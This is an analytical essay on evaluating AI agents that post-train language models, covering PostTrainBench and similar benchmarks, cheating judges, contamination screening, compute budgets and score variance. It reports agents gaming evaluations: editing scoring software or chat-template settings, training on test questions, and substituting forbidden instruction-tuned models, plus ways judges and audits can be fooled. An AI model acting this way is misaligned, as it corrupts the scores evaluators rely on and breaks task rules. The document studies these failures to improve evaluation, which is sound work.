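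Telling an agent not to cheat helps. In early trials with simpler instructions, a Codex agent changed the evaluation software to raise its score, and Claude downloaded an instruction-tuned model. The researchers then tightened the instructions and added the judge. Later, one Claude agent considered using the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, reread the task and decided it had to use the base model.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how agents respond to shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, compares runs of PostTrainBench with and without the four rules that name specific ways to cheat. Without these rules, one agent trained on the test set, and another inspected the test set and changed its training data to match. Each condition had only three runs of Opus 4.6, too few to estimate how much the rules reduce cheating. Scores without the rules should also be interpreted differently, because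 an agent told only to get the highest score might reasonably think that anything was allowed.

An agent may ignore or forget its instructions, so the judge has to check for violations. PostTrainBench's judge, which runs on GPT-5.1 Codex, gives one verdict on contamination and another on forbidden models. The judge isn't instructed to check for API use or changes to the scoring setup, so an agent could break the rules on either and still pass.

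The instructions also set two standards for doubtful data. Data is forbidden if the judge can't determine whether it overlaps with the test, but the judge should clear a run if the arguments against contamination outweigh those for it. An agent that downloads a large public collection and never checks it for test questions could pass or fail depending on which standard the judge applies.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which uses records of agents' work to score how they carry out research, checked judges of this kind by having a separate judge look for cheating in 90 PostTrainBench runs without seeing the benchmark's own rulings. The separate judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the PostTrainBench auditors had ruled against. It could not have read the script that prepared the training data for the eleventh, because that script was missing from the record.

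That is a detection rate of 91%, but with only 11 cases the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 98%. The judge gave the same verdicts when it scored these 11 runs again, which shows that it was consistent, not that it was accurate. The comparison also treats the auditors' rulings as correct, though the judge and the auditors could have missed the same well-hidden copy.

Auditors can also limit errors by recording how strong the evidence is. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for models that handle more than text, distinguishes between material that an agent could have opened, material it did open, and evidence that it used the material in a forbidden way. But its reported audit covers only one selected run of the three on each of eight benchmarks, which leaves 16 of each agent's 24 runs unaudited.

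### Screening the training data

The simplest way to look for test questions in training data is to search for matching text. In the run described in "Language models post-trained by agents: PostTrainBench", Opus 4.5 wrote such a filter for its own training data. The filter rejected any example that defined a function with one of more than 70 names from HumanEval, but the test used 150 problems, so the list probably missed many of them. It also matched a name only if a bracket came directly after it, so it would have let through a copy with "_custom" added to the name.

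Matching longer passages would catch that copy, because the description and tests were unchanged, but it would still miss a reworded or translated question. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia screened its post-training data against 30 benchmarks. Software shortlisted likely matches, and a language model then classified each as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or only similar in style.

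The screening removed only 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 test questions (6% of the total) across 22 of the 30 benchmarks. A developer can therefore contaminate a benchmark accidentally, and checking a random sample of the training data would probably miss it. An agent with ten hours has little time to screen this thoroughly, which is one reason to treat accidental contamination differently from deliberate copying.

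Screening also fails if an agent trains on one dataset and shows the auditor a different, clean one. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) reduces this risk by recording a digest of every data source. A digest is a short code calculated from the data's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. An auditor can then confirm which data went into training, but still has to check that data for test questions.

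Checking the agent's data cannot reveal test questions that the base model saw before the agent received the model. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers disclose only part of the training data for many modern models. All the agents in PostTrainBench start from the same four base models, so this earlier exposure affects comparisons between agents less than it affects claims about what the trained models know. Post-training may raise a score partly by getting a model to produce answers it had already memorised.

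### Restricting networks and hiding tests

If agents couldn't get test data or instruction-tuned models, evaluators wouldn't have to judge whether they had used them. An evaluator could cut off the internet, but agents in PostTrainBench have to find their own training data. Allowing access only to Hugging Face would still leave BFCL's mislabelled questions, the contaminated coding collection and the instruction-tuned models within reach. The evaluator could instead supply a screened copy of selected datasets, but the benchmark would then no longer test the agent's ability to find data.

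A simpler solution to the API breach is to have a separate machine do the grading and return only a score, so that the agent never needs the key.

Using a fixed training program can prevent model substitution. The workflow in *Structured Recipe Optimization* always starts from the assigned base model, so its agent cannot train a different one. The competing agents in the same study had more freedom, and only a written rule prohibited substitution. If agents write their own training code, an evaluator can compare the hash of the submitted weights with the hashes of public models, but even one more training step would change the hash.

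A hidden test helps most against memorisation. Zhong and colleagues adopted one for Agent4Sci after agents cheated in the pilot, and they found no cheating when they checked the main experiment.

Hiding the test files does little if the questions are public, because an agent that knows the benchmark's name can download them. The evaluator needs new questions, which cost money to write and must be as difficult as the old ones. New questions still won't reveal a substituted model, because Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen would do well on them for the same reason it does well on the old ones.

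### How wrong verdicts change an average

A judge can miss a run that broke the rules (a false negative) or flag an honest one (a false positive). Suppose an agent makes ten runs with a base model that scores 10%. In eight runs the agent follows the rules and scores 30%, and in two it copies the test data and scores 90%. Any run the judge flags gets the base score of 10%.

| Verdicts | Calculation | Average |
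|---|---|---|
| No audit | (8 × 30 + 2 × 90) / 10 | 42% |
| All correct | (8 × 30 + 2 × 10) / 10 | 26% |
| One copied run missed | (8 × 30 + 10 + 90) / 10 | 34% |
| One honest run flagged | (7 × 30 + 3 × 10) / 10 | 24% |

Missing one copied run (a false negative) raises the average by 8 points, and flagging one honest run (a false positive) lowers it by 2. In general, a false negative adds $(c-b)/n$ and a false positive subtracts $(h-b)/n$, where $b$ is the base score, $h$ the honest score, $c$ the score from cheating and $n$ the number of runs.

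If the judge misjudges 10% of honest runs and 10% of cheating runs, the expected average for the agent that sometimes cheats is still 26%, because the two kinds of error cancel out when four times as many of its runs are honest. But the average for an agent that never cheats falls from 30% to 28%. Its lead shrinks from 4 points to 2, even though the judge is equally accurate for both agents.

A single verdict can change PostTrainBench's ranking. Function calling has a weight of 0.0746 in the overall score, and an agent with one run per task has four function-calling runs. Wrongly flagging one that scored 90% would replace its result with a base score of about 1.5% and lower the agent's overall score by $(90-1.5)/4 \times 0.0746 = 1.7$ points. In March 2026, only 0.2 points separated the second and third agents.

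### Changes to PostTrainBench

Some agents improved their scores by changing how the evaluation presented questions to their models. A chat template is the format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, and PostTrainBench assigns a fixed one to each base model. Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3 with the wrong template, then changed a setting so that the scoring script would treat the model as a Qwen model and use the template from training. The agent mentioned this in its final message. According to the *PostTrainBench* changelog, the researchers reran the affected runs of five agents in March 2026 because agents had edited the template.

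Version 1.1 of the benchmark was released in July 2026 and version 1.2 in September. According to a third-party listing, these releases brought stricter audits, repaired scoring, a change to three judges and the removal of function calling. The listing also ranks GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in a different order in each version. It is weak evidence for these details, but the version 1.1 results show how easily a change of this kind could reverse a ranking.

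GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 in that version came entirely from the function-calling benchmark, so removing that benchmark would eliminate the lead. If the audits and scoring also changed, two agents could swap ranks even if neither had become better or worse at post-training. Finding the cause would require scoring the same saved models under both sets of rules.

How much three judges help depends on how the evaluator combines their verdicts. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote would be wrong in $3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%$ of cases. If one vote were enough to flag a run, the judges would miss only 0.1% of violations but flag 27.1% of honest runs. In practice their errors will overlap, since three judges who read the same incomplete record will all miss a script that isn't in it.

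### What a flagged run should score

Giving a flagged run the base model's score treats the agent as having added nothing. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, because the agent could have submitted the base model unchanged and scored the same. But an agent that submits no working model also gets this score, so the average doesn't distinguish cheating from inability.

A score of zero would discard the result and also penalize rule-breaking. For Opus 4.6's eight flagged HumanEval runs, it would have taken about another 0.9 points off the overall score. The penalty would make the average harder to interpret as a measure of skill and make a false positive more harmful.

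A third option is to leave flagged runs out of the average. Suppose an agent scores 30% in two honest runs and the judge flags a third. Its average is 30% if the flagged run is left out, 23.3% if that run is given a base score of 10%, and 20% if it is given a zero. Leaving the run out would favour an agent that cheats only when honest work is going badly, because its failures would disappear from the average.

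Penalizing cheating with a base score or a zero is unlikely to deter the agent during a run. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on PostTrainBench, objects that the correction comes only after the run, in a setting where the easiest way to improve is often illegitimate. The agents' instructions list the rules but don't mention the judge or the penalty. Even an agent that knew about the base-score penalty would have nothing to lose by cheating once its honest attempts had failed, because if caught it would get the same score it was going to get anyway.

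Evaluators can publish more than one number. *MMPostTrainBench* gives the raw score and the base score for each flagged run, along with the average after the penalty. Ganhotra argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that every leaderboard needs an audit trail that includes the results of audits and leakage checks, plus a second score on any cleaner subset of the test. Readers could then apply a different penalty or see whether a ranking depends on a few disputed runs.

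To claim that an agent can't do something, an evaluator has to ask what the breach would give an attacker, who doesn't have to follow the benchmark's rules. A model that has memorised 448 science questions is of little use, but training examples from a stronger model can be very useful, and so can a public model that already does the task. Kimi K2.5's substitution would therefore count as success in a test of what someone could do with an agent, provided the attacker could also download a suitable model. It doesn't show whether Kimi could train such a model if nobody had published one.

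The base score is especially misleading here because readers could take a low number as evidence that the agent can't do the task. A flagged run doesn't show whether it can, since the agent may have copied the test even though it could have succeeded honestly. The evaluator should block the shortcut and run the agent again, but keep the original breach on record as evidence of how the agent behaves when it can cheat.

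## Setting time and compute budgets

Even an honest score applies only to the budget the agent had. In 2025, a team changed the time limits on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and submitted the resulting score. The organisers thought the team had made an honest mistake, but they could no longer compare its score with the others, because an agent may do better with more time. Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced the score with a footnote until the team could resubmit.

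### What each limit rewards

An evaluator can set several limits at once, and each one favours a different skill.

| Limit on | What helps an agent most |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Working quickly and running jobs in the background |
| GPU hours | Choosing a few informative experiments |
| Language-model tokens | Reasoning briefly |
| Money | Balancing the cost of thinking against the cost of experiments |
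| Training tokens or examples | Finding data that teaches a lot per token |
| Attempts | Getting things right with little feedback |

*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prediction problems on tabular data, gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to read the task, train a model and submit predictions. A late submission counts as a timeout. The shortest limit mainly tests whether an agent can get a sensible first model working, while the longest leaves some time to improve it.

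A time limit also favours models that write quickly. If each experiment takes 20 minutes, an agent that needs 5 minutes to read the result and prepare the next one can run 24 in ten hours, while an agent that needs 25 minutes can run 13. If each experiment takes an hour, the counts are 9 and 7, so speed matters less. An agent's speed also depends partly on how busy the model's servers are, so *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that look for faults in other code, leaves out queues and maintenance pauses when it analyses the effect of time.

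An agent can also save time by working while its experiments run. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours and found large differences in how often they did this. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used background jobs to keep working. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so less often, and at the longer limits they spent about half their time waiting.

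The best model in that study depends on which resource the evaluator limits. With the full time, Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% and Astra scored 44.2%. Fable used 211 million tokens per attempt and Astra used 89 million. Astra scored higher than any other model at every token count its runs reached, but its tokens cost more, so an Astra attempt cost $235 and a Fable attempt cost $105. Astra would therefore be the best choice under a limit of 80 million tokens, and Fable would be the best choice under a limit of $110. At $50, the best choice would be GPT-6.1 Sol.

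In ParetoRSI-Gym, Wang and colleagues limit the training data as well as the agent's time. In each of the five rounds, the agent can train on at most 15 million tokens and 40,000 examples, and has about 30 minutes and $3 of language-model use to choose them. An agent that uses both data limits in full has an average of 375 tokens per example. If it picks mathematics solutions of 4,000 tokens, it can fit only 3,750 of them. Because of this trade-off, Claude Code chose the short solutions that hurt Olmo's mathematics score. A limit on examples alone would have removed the incentive to choose short ones, but an agent could then have used far more compute by choosing long ones.

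Training time counts toward the agent's ten-hour budget in PostTrainBench but not toward its 30-minute budget in ParetoRSI-Gym. Agents in PostTrainBench therefore also have to predict how long a training job will take, which Opus 4.5 failed to do in its HumanEval run.

### RE-Bench and human experts

MLE-bench normally gives agents 24 hours, but compares them with people who entered Kaggle competitions, which usually stay open for weeks or months. RE-Bench, which the non-profit evaluation group METR published in 2024, was an early attempt at a fairer comparison. It gave agents and human experts the same open-ended machine-learning research problems and compared their scores at equal budgets.

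According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the human experts had eight hours per problem and were told to get the highest score they could, rather than to reach a pass mark. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

The problems measure different things, so RE-Bench normalises the scores before combining them. Cole and colleagues use the same approach. If $b$ is the score of the solution the agent starts with, $c$ is a ceiling and $r$ is the agent's result, the normalised score is

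$$\max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right).$$

For example, if a program initially takes 100 seconds, the ceiling is 20 seconds and the agent gets it down to 40, the score is 60/80, or 0.75. The score depends on the ceiling, and in *OWE-Bench* some ceilings are exact answers while others are estimates of what is possible, so 0.75 may be much harder to reach on one task than on another.

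Agents did better than experts on RE-Bench at small time budgets and worse at large ones, according to METR (2026). An evaluator who tested only one time limit would have missed this reversal and concluded either that agents were better or that experts were, depending on the limit.

Those results describe the agents of 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* later used six of the problems to estimate the length of tasks that agents could complete. It counted an agent as successful if the agent matched the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. This method produces one simple number, but it treats an agent that just misses the experts' average the same as one that makes no progress.

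### Comparing agents and people by cost

METR has since proposed a measure that keeps the whole curve and uses money instead of time. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement as the agent. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used a language model's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

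Six agents then started from a training-time record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including GPU time, and the scaffold prompted them to continue because agents often declared themselves finished too early. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest and made training about 1.5% faster.

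These figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The setup may also have made agents look expensive, because they had constant access to 32 GPUs and experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient scaffold would cut the cost but would probably not increase the largest speed-up the agents found.

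### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with an eight-hour budget can give an agent one eight-hour run, or give it two four-hour runs and keep the better result. Splitting the time helps if results vary a lot between runs or if the agent makes little progress after the first few hours. But in the second run, the agent can't build on its work from the first.

If $f(t)$ is the average score of a run of length $t$, and $g$ is what the evaluator gains by choosing the better of two runs, splitting a budget $T$ in half pays off when

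$$g > f(T) - f(T/2).$$

(The section "How much scores vary from run to run" covers the size of $g$.) Cole and colleagues note that some agents did best on RE-Bench with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts. An agent's curve can therefore look better or worse depending on how the evaluator divides the time. A fair comparison has to count the total time, including the attempts the evaluator discards.

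Cole and colleagues tested the choice again with newer models. On five tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had either one full-length run or two half-length runs, and in the second case submitted whichever result scored better on the practice cases. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full one. Choosing the better of two reduced the gap by 4.0 points, to 5.7 (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). Even choosing by the hidden test scores, which an agent couldn't do in practice, would have left a gap of 3.4 points.

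The loss was largest, at 13 points, on the task that involved training a model. On two other tasks, one long run and two short ones tied. Splitting the time didn't help on any task, but the test covered only two models and one way to split the time, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for weaker agents that stall early.

### Early stopping on PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* also tested shorter time limits. After one hour, agents averaged about 10–12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models. Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% in the standard ten hours, so the one-hour average represents between a quarter and a half of its gain. Its score levelled off at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten.

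The researchers also tried a limit of 20 hours but dropped the experiment because agents often stopped before using ten. Under the normal limit, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two to three hours. Agents could check how much time was left, and Opus 4.5 did so regularly, but they didn't have to use all of it.

Among agents using the same scaffold, those that ran longer tended to score higher. A better agent may have more ideas to try, so this doesn't prove that stopping early lowered the scores. The direct test is to make an agent continue. PostTrainBench's leaderboard has entries marked "Reprompted", for which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. In April 2026, the leaderboard's maintainers added GPT-5.5 both with and without reprompting.

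Reprompting an agent to continue makes its score less useful as a measure of how well it manages its own time. But the score becomes better evidence for a claim that the agent can't do a task, because an attacker can also easily type "continue".

A budget can also be spent on more reasoning, which had opposite effects on two models' PostTrainBench scores. The table shows scores at different reasoning effort settings, with the average tokens and time per run.

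| Model and effort | Score | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, low | 15.5% | 1.1 million | 3 h 45 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, medium | 19.7% | 1.0 million | 4 h 3 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high | 17.2% | 1.9 million | 5 h 29 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium | 13.8% | 10.6 million | 53 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high | 17.8% | 29.1 million | 1 h 39 min |

The researchers suggest that high effort hurt GPT-5.1 Codex Max by filling its context, the text the model can work with at one time. The scaffold then had to condense earlier work more often, which can lose details. Scores varied by several points between runs, so neither difference is firmly established, but an evaluator can't assume that the highest setting gives the best result. GPT-5.3 Codex used less than a fifth of its ten hours at either setting, so a longer limit alone would probably have made little difference.

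### How the stated limit changes the work

A time limit can change an agent's score even if the agent never reaches it. Cole and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the same task and tools but told it that it had either four or eight hours. On a task to design an electric aircraft, it scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four. No run reached its limit, and the agent often stopped after about one hour when told it had four.

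On the aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked just as long with a stated limit of eight hours as with one of sixteen, and it scored the same. Across all the tasks, Fable 5.2 used 82–88% of whatever limit it had, while Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of theirs.

This makes it risky to estimate the effect of a short limit from longer runs. *CheckerBench* calculates scores for limits of 10 to 50 minutes by checking which of its existing runs had finished by then, which takes much less compute than running the agents again. But an agent planning for a longer run may still be working at the cut-off, even if it could have submitted something simpler in time, so its estimated score would be too low. The estimate could instead be too high for an agent like Opus 5.5, whose eight-hour runs often finished within four hours and scored better than its real four-hour runs.

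Telling an agent to continue after it has finished may not be equivalent to giving it a longer limit from the start. When Cole and colleagues gave completed full-length runs one more hour on two tasks, scores rose by only half a point on average (interval −1.0 to 2.0). This comparison is only suggestive, because these were not the tasks on which Opus gained most from a longer stated limit. Still, an evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do in 20 hours should tell it that it has 20 hours and prompt it to continue if it stops early.

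### What a full evaluation costs

The GPUs for a full PostTrainBench evaluation cost $700 to $840 at the paper's assumed rate of $2.50 to $3 per GPU hour. The fees for the agent's language model vary much more. The paper lists them "per run", which appears to mean all 28 tasks, since the one Opus 4.5 task with a published cost came to only $4.62.

| Agent | Model fees | GPU cost | Total for one pass | Total for three passes |
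|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Codex) | Under $35 | $700–840 | Under $875 | Under $2,625 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) | About $420 | $700–840 | $1,120–1,260 | $3,360–3,780 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | $600–750 | $700–840 | $1,300–1,590 | $3,900–4,770 |
| Qwen3 Max (Claude Code) | About $910 | $700–840 | $1,610–1,750 | $4,830–5,250 |

These totals are based on every run using its full ten hours, and they exclude the final scoring and the check for cheating. An evaluator who releases the GPU as soon as the agent stops will pay less. At 53 minutes per task, GPT-5.3 Codex on medium effort would need about 25 GPU hours, or $75 at the higher price.

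Qwen3 Max had the highest fees and scored slightly below the untrained base models, so spending more on a model doesn't guarantee a better result. *OWE-Bench* is much more expensive to run. With eight attempts at each of 26 tasks, model fees alone come to about $22,000 for Fable 5.2 and $49,000 for Astra. These costs explain why evaluators use short limits and few repeats. To measure the gain from building, they would also need to decide how much to spend on direct answers (discussed in "Estimating how much the build route adds").

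### Extrapolating to larger budgets

An attacker may be able to spend far more compute on a task than a benchmark allows, because the evaluator has to pay for every task and the attacker may need only one trained model. PostTrainBench allows ten hours on one GPU per task, which costs up to $30. A hundred times as much compute would cost up to $3,000, which many individuals could afford.

The attacker could also spend that $3,000 in several ways. One GPU could run for 1,000 hours (about six weeks), which helps only if the agent keeps making progress. A hundred GPUs could run for ten hours, but the agent would have to be able to use them together, and GPT-4o apparently didn't use even a second GPU on MLE-bench. The attacker could also start a hundred separate ten-hour runs and keep the best model. Testing one of these options wouldn't show what the other two could achieve.

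Evaluators can test a few budgets and extend the trend. A common assumption is that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, $d$. If an agent scores $s_0$ with budget $B_0$, its predicted score with a larger budget $B$ is

$$s(B) = s_0 + d \log_2\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right).$$

Suppose an agent scores 40% with ten GPU hours and gains five points each time the compute doubles, on a task where 60% would be dangerous. At that rate, it would reach 60% after four doublings, at 160 GPU hours. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, which would raise the score to 73%. The evaluators therefore could not claim that the agent was safe from misuse by someone with 100 times their compute, even though it scored 20 points below the threshold in their test.

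The actual gain per doubling may rise or fall as the time limit grows. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time to the full time, a range of seven doublings. The GPT models gained about five points with each doubling, consistent with the formula. The Claude models gained about two points per doubling at the shortest limits and about ten at the longest. Extending their early trend would have predicted a total gain of about 14 points, but the true total would be about 42 if the gain per doubling rose steadily from two to ten.

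The ranking of the models also changed with the time limit. Astra led Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. They were level at a quarter, and Fable led by ten points at the full limit. An evaluator who used short runs to decide which model to test more closely could have chosen the wrong one.

In other cases, extending the early trend would overestimate progress. Opus 4.5 levelled off on PostTrainBench after five hours, and GPT-5 found almost nothing on the NanoGPT speedrun however much it spent. One explanation, from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026), is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like someone who can pick only the apples within reach. They find these quickly and then stall, while people can go on to harder ones. A better model gives a one-time jump in progress because it can reach more improvements.

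If this is right, much larger budgets will add little until a better model or scaffold is available. A forum version of the essay, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, puts the limit for the agents of March 2026 at around a month of professional effort, on what it calls a very loose reading of the evidence. METR's later estimate for NanoGPT was far lower, with a horizon of $3,300, or about 22 hours at the $150 an hour METR assumed for human work. However, METR's agents started from a record that already included work by other agents, which the apple-picking model predicts would leave them less to find.

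The apple-picking model gives some support to inability claims, but only if the attacker works solely through the agent. A person who adds one good idea may help a stalled agent make progress again, as happened when Lim and colleagues told a post-training agent to switch strategies. The model also applies to problems where progress comes in many small steps. If a dangerous task needs a single training job of 50 GPU hours, the curve could stay flat up to 40 hours and then rise sharply.

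Scores at different budgets can support a claim about the range of budgets tested. If an agent's scores stay far below the threshold from one GPU hour to a hundred, and repeated runs agree, that is good evidence that an attacker with similar tools and up to a hundred GPU hours would also fall short. If the scores are still rising at the largest budget, the evaluators cannot rule out success with a larger one. If the scores have levelled off, the evaluators may be able to tell from the logs whether the agent ran out of ideas, failed to use its hardware or stopped early. Only running out of ideas gives much reason to expect that the agent would also fail with a larger budget.

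Evaluators don't need to test every task at every budget. They could run all 28 PostTrainBench tasks for ten hours each, then give 1,000 GPU hours to the task closest to the danger they are worried about. At $3 per GPU hour, the short runs would cost $840 and the long run $3,000. If model fees rose in proportion, a model as expensive as Opus 4.6 would add $2,100 to $2,700 to the cost of the long run. That is less than METR was prepared to spend on a single NanoGPT run.

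## How much scores vary from run to run

An agent given the same task, tools and budget can produce very different artifacts from run to run. Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on PFDelta, the electricity-grid problem in Agent4Sci. The agent improved the published model by about 65% in two runs and about 31% in the other two, so an evaluation based on a single run could have reported either figure.

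### Four sources of variation

An agent's choices can differ from run to run because a language model picks its words partly at random. A small difference early in a run can lead the agent to use a different dataset or training method, or to finish earlier. Zhong and colleagues note that scores differ between runs even with identical seeds and hardware.

If evaluators rerun the agent's final training script with a new seed, they get a model with different weights and usually a slightly different score.

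The trained model's score varies because the model may answer the same question differently each time and because the test includes only a sample of the possible questions. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so a model that would solve 5% of all such problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Repeating the test averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but only adding questions reduces the error from which questions were chosen. When two agents' models are tested on the same questions, part of this error cancels out of the comparison.

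A language model judge may give the same essay or piece of medical advice different marks on two readings. A judge that looks for cheating can make scores vary much more. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of honest runs, and an honest function-calling run scores 90%. A flagged run drops to a base score of about 1.5%, so the wrong flags alone give the scores of honest runs a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} \times 88.5 \approx 27$ points.

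### Why extra evaluations can't replace extra runs

Suppose an evaluator makes $R$ runs of an agent, repeats the final training $T$ times per run with new seeds, tests each trained model $E$ times and has a judge grade each test $J$ times. Let $\sigma_A$, $\sigma_T$, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_J$ be the standard deviations due to the agent, the training seed, the evaluation and the judge. If the four sources are independent, the variance of the overall mean is

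$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{RT} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RTE} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{RTEJ}.$$

Only increasing $R$, the number of agent runs, reduces the agent's contribution to the variance of the mean. Testing one model a hundred times gives a precise score for that model but no information about what the agent would have built in another run. The table shows the standard error of the mean for invented standard deviations of 3 points for the agent, 1.5 for the seed, 1 for the evaluation and 0.5 for the judge.

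| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One run, one training, one evaluation | 3.5 |
| One run, one training, 100 evaluations | 3.4 |
| One run, ten trainings, one evaluation each | 3.1 |
| Four runs, one training and one evaluation each | 1.8 |
| Ten runs, one training and one evaluation each | 1.1 |

With a single run, the standard error can never fall below 3 points, however many times the evaluator retrains and retests.

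Retraining can still show where the variation comes from. Suppose the evaluator retrains each run's final recipe with three seeds and finds a standard deviation of 1.5 points within runs and 3.2 between the run averages. The agent's own variance is then $3.2^2 - 1.5^2/3 = 9.5$, a standard deviation of 3.1 points. This works only if the evaluator leaves out the model the agent submitted. If the agent trained five versions and kept the best, that model's score is partly due to luck, and retraining with new seeds will give a lower score on average.

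### Three runs per agent on PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* reports three runs per task for the leading agents and one for the others. In the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 ± 1.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4 ± 2.4, where the second number is the standard deviation. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.8^2}{3} + \frac{2.4^2}{3}} = 1.7.$$

The difference is 1.8 points, about one standard error. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends from roughly −3 to +7, so the results don't show which agent is better. The same calculation doesn't show a clear difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which placed fifth with 19.7 ± 2.5. It does show one between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on medium effort, which scored 13.8 ± 0.8.

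Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, an observed deviation of 2.4 is compatible with a true one from about 1.2 to 15. Pooling the ten agents that have repeated runs gives a better estimate, provided their scores all vary by about the same amount. The pooled deviation is 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 3.7.

Going by that figure, two agents with a single run each would typically differ by about 3.5 points even if they were equally good. The comparison of scaffolds also looks weaker. Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 ± 4.5 over three runs in Claude Code and 17.3 in its only run in OpenCode. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a large effect of the scaffold could easily have gone unnoticed. The 12-point drop for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in OpenCode is about four standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

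### What the function-calling deviations measure

The deviations are far larger for single benchmarks than for the overall score. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5 ± 40.8 on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. *PostTrainBench* describes its deviations as "across runs" but doesn't specify whether a run is one trained model or a full pass over all four base models.

If BFCL's score had a deviation of 40.8 between full passes, BFCL alone, with its weight of 0.0746, would give the overall score a deviation of 0.0746 × 40.8 = 3.0 points. That is hard to reconcile with the published overall deviation of 2.4 unless other benchmarks moved in the opposite direction by chance.

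A stronger clue is GPT-5.1 Codex Max's result of 30.8 ± 50.8, which matches the mean and deviation of three scores of 89.5%, 1.5% and 1.5%. The agent therefore seems to have succeeded in a third of its runs and ended at the base score in the rest. If the deviation was calculated across full passes, each with one run per base model, then all four base models succeeded in the same pass and failed in the other two. More likely, each base model had one success in three runs, and the researchers averaged the four models' deviations. If four successes were spread at random over the 12 runs, there would be a 16% chance of exactly one per base model and a 0.6% chance of all four in the same pass.

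This explanation also accounts for the BFCL deviations of 38.8 for GPT-5.4 and 38.2 for GPT-5.3 Codex on high effort. Both are close to three quarters of 50.8, as they would be if three of the four base models had mixed results and the fourth always succeeded or always failed. It doesn't explain why Opus 4.5's overall deviation of 4.5 is larger than its benchmark deviations would predict on either reading, though three runs could produce that by chance.

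The benchmark deviations are therefore probably for single trained models. An average over four base models varies about half as much if their results are independent, so GPT-5.2's BFCL average has a deviation of about 20 points rather than 41. Almost none of the runs scored near that average of 30.8%, since the agent's models apparently got either about 90% of function calls right or almost none. Some of the failures may be runs that the judge flagged, because this agent repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions.

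The paper also gives two deviations for the same overall score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scores 19.7 ± 2.5 in the main results and 19.7 ± 8.3 in the comparison of reasoning effort. With a deviation of 8.3, its three overall scores would range from about 11% to 28%, while the best agent averaged 23.2%. The 8.3 is probably an error, because the deviations on the seven benchmarks suggest an overall deviation of about 2.3.

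### Repeated seeds in ParetoRSI-Gym

In ParetoRSI-Gym, Wang and colleagues used three seeds for Claude Code and Codex and one for CheetahClaw, and reported deviations only for Qwen3-4B. Most are between one and three points, but the deviation is 5.6 points for Claude Code's final mathematics score and 6.9 for Codex's code score. Codex's average code score was 1.2 points below the base model's, with a standard error of 4.0, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

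It is unclear whether each seed repeated the whole run or only the training. Wang and colleagues call the seeds "training seeds" and count nine independent curation runs, one for each combination of agent and base model. This suggests that the agent chose its data once per combination and only the training was repeated. But they also measure how much the datasets overlap between runs with the same agent and base model, which requires at least two separate selections of data for the same combination.

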